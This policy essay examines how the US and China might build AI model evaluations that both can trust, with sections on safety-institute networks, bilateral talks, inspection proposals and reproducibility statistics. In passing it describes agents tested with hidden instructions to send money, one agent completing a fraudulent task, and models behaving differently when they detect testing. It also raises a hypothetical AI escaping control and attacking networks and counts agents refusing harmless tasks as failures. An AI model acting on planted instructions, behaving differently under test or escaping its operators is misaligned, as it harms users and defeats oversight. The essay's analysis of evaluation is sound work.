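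The agent test produced much worse results. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave agents openly malicious tasks, such as finding a fake passport, and harmless tasks containing a trap, such as reading a file with a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, so not every failure was dangerous. Some agents noticed that the situation was artificial. One completed a fraudulent task while warning people to use such simulations responsibly.

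Each model faced only 156 tasks in each language. If we treat them as a random sample, which they were not, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08

That is eight percentage points either way, so a gap of a few points between two languages means almost nothing. Seah and colleagues also say this, and they put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on the figures. Both tests were meant mainly to improve testing methods, and neither could settle a dispute between governments about whether a particular model was safe.

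The members did not have equal roles. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the grading tools. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them. Canada is not recorded as running a model in any of the three tests, so the division did not simply follow wealth. The records do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. A friendly government can contribute tasks and languages without controlling the test, but a rival would probably ask for much more control before it trusted the results.

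The United States helped lead the pilot but did not take part in the agent test, and Vij and colleagues do not list it as a participant in the language test. Its reasons are not public. Adan and colleagues found no joint test after July 2025.

### A shared method without the hardest parts

In July 2026 the network's members published their first common guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), under the network's initials, NAAIMES. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. Under the guidance, an evaluator first decides why it is testing and exactly what to measure. It then picks existing tests of that ability, scores every model by the same rules, and compares a sample of the automatic grades with human ones.

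Much of the guidance concerns "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator phrased the request badly, so evaluators vary the prompts and settings, and record each change and its effect. These records would matter a great deal between rivals, because a government could make its own industry's model look harmless by trying less hard to elicit its abilities, without falsifying anything. An outsider could notice this only from a detailed record.

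The members also point out that developers may have trained a model on the test questions, which inflates its score, and that keeping the questions private reduces this risk. Partners can share the questions among themselves, but a rival who can't see them can't check the test and would have to take the result on trust.

The guidance does not cover agents, adversarial attacks on safeguards, or studies of whether a model makes people better at causing harm. It also does not cover how to interpret results. In 1959 American and Soviet seismologists had most of the same measurements but disagreed about which to count and what they meant, so a shared method of producing results would not by itself have saved their agreement. The members met in Seoul around the time of publication and plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions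 in AI measurement* (2026).

### How the network looks from Beijing

The American government does not present the network as neutral. In February 2026, NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, described CAISI as the network's founder and said that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). Chinese officials can therefore find a hostile purpose in a member's published statement, without having to infer it from the list of members.

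The network's methods also have an American source, as the members say their guidance builds most notably on a NIST document. That may be because NIST's work is good, and nothing in the steps above favours American models. But if China joined now, others would already have chosen the starting point.

Chinese experts who support talks with the United States have objected to this kind of arrangement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, summarises several of their views from May 2026. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange model evaluation methods and incident reports, but said China would not accept "frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". She also argued that AI governance could not be a closed club of a few technological powers. She was not speaking for the government, though her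 position resembles the official one. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, stressed the UN's central role and said China was ready to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua.

The network's origin also seems to have influenced Washington. The administration stayed in the network, which it says its own agency founded and which does not include China, while rejecting several bodies that do. However, membership requires very little of the administration, and its absence from the agent test suggests limited enthusiasm.

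### China's own association

China's counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins, drawing on dozens of interviews. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute. The next month, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Several groups then seem to have competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

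The association included many of China's main AI institutions rather than just one. Tsinghua University lists eight founders, including itself, Peking University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two government-linked research bodies. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* describes the association as a loose network without a secretariat.

CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad, and Singer and colleagues found little sign that it was set up to test models. Some of its members do test them, including for abilities such as advising users on dangerous chemicals. Its leaders have credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. The Soviet scientists at Pugwash were in a similar position, since they were close enough to their government to be worth talking to but did not formally commit it to anything.

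DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association as an attempt to gain a place alongside the other institutes. It isn't clear whether China ever applied to the network or whether the members would have accepted it. The network has added no members since, and it has not published a test with a Chinese partner. Contact seems to happen mostly through individuals. Andrew Yao, a leading figure in the association, advises Bengio's report and helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, unofficial meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings.

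### What a closed group protects

The best argument for keeping China out is that some test methods are themselves dangerous. Questions that test whether a model can help design a pathogen may also show a reader which problems matter in designing one. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold such material, along with details of successful attacks on safeguards. An agency is more likely to share the withheld material with allies than with a military competitor.

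Even allies find it difficult to share information about AI models. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that information about a model's abilities is often commercially sensitive and can affect national security, and that the institutes work under different laws. The network's published tests relied largely on public questions, so there is little public evidence that its closed membership has led to much sharing of sensitive methods, though members may share more in private.

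Excluding China from the published work therefore protects very little, since any Chinese laboratory can read it. A Chinese laboratory could also repeat most of the language test, because both models were open-weight and Singapore put the questions online. Beijing would not have to trust the network for tests of that kind, just as Soviet physicists did not have to trust CERN.

Separate testing can also lead to agreement. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, reports that the Shanghai AI Lab ran its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered the results similar to his company's. This is only one executive's comparison, but it concerns a subject on which one might have expected the two sides to disagree.

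Closed models are a harder case. If CAISI announced that an American company's unreleased model was safe, China could not run the model to check, and CAISI could not check a Chinese model that its developer kept private. The network can help its members trust each other's results on such models, but it has no way to help Beijing trust them. Members can still use the results to guide their own decisions, but the results could not support a deal in which each side limits its models because it believes the other is doing the same.

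### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks about AI in Geneva in May 2024, the same month as the Seoul summit. Singer explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

Singer thinks the talks failed to make meaningful progress, but the newsletter AI Safety in China credits them with an agreement later that year to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Both accounts may be right, since the two governments could agree about nuclear weapons without either revealing how it tested AI. They did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

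The two governments had organised the meeting together, so neither could complain that a rival had founded it. The talks stalled because the two sides wanted different things from them, and creating the forum jointly could not change that.

### Direct talks resume

In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing and the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks within four to eight weeks. They did not take place until September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

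Holding the talks inside the trade negotiations probably made them easier to arrange, but it also put them close to the subject that had divided the two sides in Geneva. Singer had argued that Washington should reject any deal that offered chips in exchange for safety commitments. At least one Chinese negotiator had probably thought of such a deal.

Later that month Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the AI agreement. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes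 the term AI, while the Chinese text called it the "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless if it only reflects Trump's taste in words, but a disagreement about the forum's purpose could cause trouble later, as it did after the superpowers sent their experts to Geneva in 1958 with different ideas of what the meeting was for.

Even using a channel for reporting incidents could require real trust. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Suppose Chinese officials reported that a system had escaped its operators' control and was breaking into American networks. Washington might have only hours to decide whether this was an honest warning or a cover story, and acting on the warning would mean relying heavily on China's account. So far, officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what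 would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent described the next step in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is close to what Singer, Cai and Xiao had sought, so specialists in both countries seem to agree on what to discuss. Singer would still withhold some information, such as how evaluators get models to reveal sensitive data. Bessent described an exchange of methods without joint tests or a right to inspect, and neither government would have to accept the other's findings. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

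The next round of the dialogue was due around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, where Trump and Xi planned to meet. As of early December, neither government appears to have publicly confirmed that the round took place or announced any result. The two leaders also planned to meet at the G20 summit in Florida.

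## What would an assessment need for both Washington and Beijing to rely on it?

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would fall well short of reliance. If Washington relied on an assessment, it might, for example, spend longer on safety work because the assessment had found that Chinese models could not yet help anyone design a pathogen. Beijing might do the same after a finding about American models. No existing body is known to produce findings that either government uses in this way. Researchers have proposed several bodies that might, and the historical cases suggest what problems each would face.

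### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government, so they proposed two. Governments and scientists would write a UN report together over several years, as they do for the IPCC, and it would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks. A smaller group of independent scientists would write a yearly report on the most advanced systems, and governments would have little say in it beyond endorsing its questions. The UN could formally request the yearly report to use in its own, but should not depend on it, because states that felt excluded might reject the UN's report too.

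The UN instead chose a yearly report without a plenary, which resembles an option that Pouget and colleagues had warned against. They feared that a scientist-led UN process would water down the discussion of risk and still fail to win governments' support. The panel's first report led with a warning, so the panel has not watered down the discussion so far. Support is weaker, at least in Washington, but American officials also turned away from the IPCC, where they could block any sentence. A plenary might have won over some governments, but it would have slowed the panel down, and an AI assessment that took five years would describe models that few people still used.

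The yearly report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues compared three candidates. They rated the network of AI safety institutes weak on global inclusiveness. The OECD had the most experience with such reports, but they doubted that China could join as an equal partner. They considered the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, the most independent and inclusive, but were unsure of its competence and funding. The council succeeded one of the sponsors of the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Such a host is unlikely to offend any government, but its work may also be easy for governments to ignore.

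### A commission with little science to summarise

In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI modeled on the IPCC, but doubted that it would work. They noted that 234 scientists from 66 countries had drawn on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, no established discipline would shield them from political pressure. They concluded that smaller, less official panels might better suit such a fast-moving subject.

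The Geneva test-ban talks support this worry, because each side read thin data in the way that suited its government. Research on AI risk has grown a great deal since 2023, but competent experts still disagree on the central questions, such as whether people could lose control of a future system.

### Inspecting software

An "IAEA for AI" would require the most trust. Ho and colleagues suggested that states could refuse to import AI from countries that such an organisation had not certified, much as they refuse flights from countries that fail international aviation standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would audit the largest models and could halt their development. A model would count as one of the largest if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations.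 The paper reviews proposals that put this threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

Hatz lists objections to the nuclear comparison: AI is mostly software, private companies develop it, it changes faster than institutions do, and governments do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. The first matters most for inspection. The IAEA's stocktaking can detect stolen plutonium because the material is missing from the store, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would not reveal it.

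Some researchers therefore propose that inspectors count the specialised chips developers need for training, which are physical and come from only a few suppliers. Hatz reports that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that controlling them does little to contain a trained model once someone has published it.

Both superpowers supported IAEA safeguards on other countries' plants without having to open their own weapons plants. But an AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, because they have the leading developers. The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer precedent, since it also covers work that is easy to hide and that private companies do. Wasil and colleagues recount that the convention has no inspectors, that the Soviet Union secretly violated it until defectors exposed the programme, and that the United States rejected a proposed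 verification method to protect proprietary information.

Fairness would also be a problem. One study that Hatz reviews infers from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. A rule that froze current positions would now disadvantage China less, so American officials might be the ones to object.

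### Joint work on narrow problems

In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compares this with other American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary of the findings, sharing simple devices takes little trust, but sharing complex ones takes close technical cooperation, which can expose secrets on both sides.

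RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a cautious lesson from the same locks. It says the two governments should probably avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk management and incident reporting, because US technical help could make Chinese AI more capable as well as safer.

Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China began between very unequal partners. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer eager to learn and the United States as pre-eminent in every part of the field. The two countries are now close in AI capability, so each has more to lose by revealing its work to the other.

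*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four dangers of working together. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper then assesses four kinds of work against these dangers, relying on expert judgement rather than measurement.

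"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" finds verification research and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. Verification research covers methods for confirming a developer's claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. If the method works as intended, the other side learns only whether the claim is true. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over each other's territory with sensors whose resolution they had agreed on beforehand. One side could still hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and use it to fake compliance, so the paper proposes developing such tools in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw.

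Evaluations are riskier because the techniques that testers use to elicit a model's best performance can also improve the model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. The exchange of evaluation practices that Bessent described therefore falls into one of the two harder categories, though Bucknall and colleagues think the risk is low for abilities that are not sensitive.

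### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are AI's closest equivalent to Pugwash. Chinese and Western scientists have met there since 2023, when they called for "coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance". At a later meeting in Venice they identified verification research as something the two sides could do together, which Bucknall and colleagues have since judged relatively safe. The two judgments are linked, since some of the paper's authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues.

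Chinese scientists helped convene the dialogues from the start, so the dialogues did not begin as a Western project. But Pugwash scientists could point to a specific proposal, the sealed seismic stations, that appeared in a Soviet offer three months later. No proposal from the dialogues is known to have appeared in a government's offer.

The international discussion also depends on a small group of people. Bengio has led both international reports, taken part in the dialogues, and co-authored both Ho and colleagues' paper and Bucknall and colleagues' paper. This overlap helps the efforts fit together, but an official who distrusted him would have a reason to doubt all of them.

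Unofficial meetings can at least keep experts in contact when governments stop talking. According to the American non-profit NTI, the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down, but American and Chinese experts met at the centre again in July 2026.

### What makes AI harder to assess

Companies hold much of the evidence. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect companies' data and remove sensitive details before sharing it. Some American companies have gone further and promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) calls for those evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies and refuse payment that depends on their findings.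 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that they do not get the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Rules about money and ownership protect evaluators from company pressure, but Chinese officials would also want to know which government the evaluators might answer to.

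AI models, unlike plutonium, change within months, so a finding about one version may not hold for its successor. Testing only finished models would also miss risks that arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, as Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo has an interest in this argument because its business is testing models and it is one of OpenAI's four assessors, but the argument is sound. A rival government would care about unreleased models at least as much as released ones.

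Sharing tests can also be dangerous, because a precise measure of a harmful ability gives a developer something to aim for. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a possible way round this, which Google DeepMind tried in August. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI, each submitted secret questions for a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model and the questions were brought together only inside an "enclave", a sealed area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The testers never saw the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and Google never saw the questions or the answers.

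This resembles the sealed stations of 1962, and a rival would again ask who made the seal. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud service, so Chinese officials would have to trust American hardware. American officials would have the same problem with a Chinese enclave.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, and may act more safely than they otherwise would, whereas an earthquake is unaffected by being recorded. This could mislead both governments even if nobody intends it, because two institutes could agree on how a model behaves in tests and both be wrong about how it behaves in use.

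Even without these problems, evaluation is an immature science. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

### Two institutes, one model, two scores

Neither government is likely to take the other's word, so an assessment that both relied on would need findings that each could reproduce. Both can already try to reproduce findings about open-weight models. For example, an American and a Chinese institute could download the same model and give it the same 100 tasks. The American institute might record 30 successes and the Chinese one 45.

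The gap might be luck, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The standard error of the difference measures how far apart two scores typically drift by chance:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.068

That is about 6.8 percentage points. The 15-point gap is 2.2 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this big only about 3 times in 100. The formula treats the two sets of tasks as separate samples, but both institutes used the same tasks, some of which the model will nearly always pass or nearly always fail. Chance would therefore produce smaller gaps than the formula suggests.

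If the institutes had compared 20 models in this way and reported only the largest gap, there would be a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one gap that large by luck. They should therefore decide in advance which comparisons count.

If luck is unlikely, many explanations remain:

- The institutes worded the instructions differently, or in different languages.
- One allowed the model more attempts, more time or better tools.
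- One ran a compressed copy of the model, which is cheaper but often less capable.
- One graded more strictly.
- One setup looked more like a test, and the model behaved differently.
- One institute had practised on these tasks.
- One wanted a particular result.

Each government could easily assume the last of these. Three further steps would help to narrow the list, and the results shown are invented.

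| Step | What the institutes do | A possible result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed settings | Check that they have identical files, fix the instructions, attempts, tools and time limits, and run the tasks again | 37 and 40 successes | Different settings caused most of the gap |
| Swapped task sets | Each writes 100 new tasks, and both run both sets | Each scores higher on its own tasks | Familiarity with the tasks raises scores |
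| Blind duplicates | Each grades all 200 original answers without knowing who produced them, with some answers included twice | The American graders accept only 31 of the 45 Chinese successes | Stricter American grading explains most of the gap |

Having graders mark the same answers more than once shows how often they disagree with themselves. The IAEA's laboratories follow a similar principle by analysing samples without knowing which country they came from.

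Suppose instead that the Chinese institute still got higher scores from the model on both new task sets, and that American graders accepted the answers. Its score would then be the better guide to what the model can do, because it had brought out more of the model's abilities. The two governments could agree beforehand to use the higher score once both sides' graders had confirmed it, so that an institute could not make a model look harmless by testing it badly.

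Detecting smaller disagreements takes many more tasks: each institute would need about 750 to distinguish a five-point gap from chance with similar confidence. The method also cannot detect a mistake that both institutes make, and it works only if both can run the model.

Institutes from friendly countries tried something like the first stage in their 2024 pilot. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the pilot as a proof of concept. No comparable American-Chinese test is on the public record.

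### What the sceptics think is realistic

At a Brookings Institution event on 6 October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, according to China Daily. He said that the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need, and that standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

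Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expected at best something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition. He favoured non-binding technical exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI, how to test models that recognise tests and how to build secure enclosures for models. Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted to start with limited sharing about incidents, using public information at first. That would suit the alert system that the two governments were already exploring, as *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported in September. Chan also thought it mattered that the talks were official, because Chinese participants need approval from the top.

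The sceptics' case is strong for 2026. Every proposal for inspection would require the two governments to accept more than they have accepted anywhere else in AI, and the American government has refused even to endorse a summary of published research. But testing an open-weight model twice would fit within the sceptics' limits, because it reveals no secret model and the institutes could choose tasks that reveal no dangerous knowledge. It would also begin to supply the data that Lewis finds missing.

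The seismologists' trials did this for the test ban, years before anyone negotiated the treaty. But the seismologists had two decades and studied rocks that stayed the same, while American and Chinese testers would have to start again with every important model. The testers would therefore gain more from agreeing on a procedure than on any one result. The procedure should cover what happens when their results differ, which the Geneva experts of 1958 left open.
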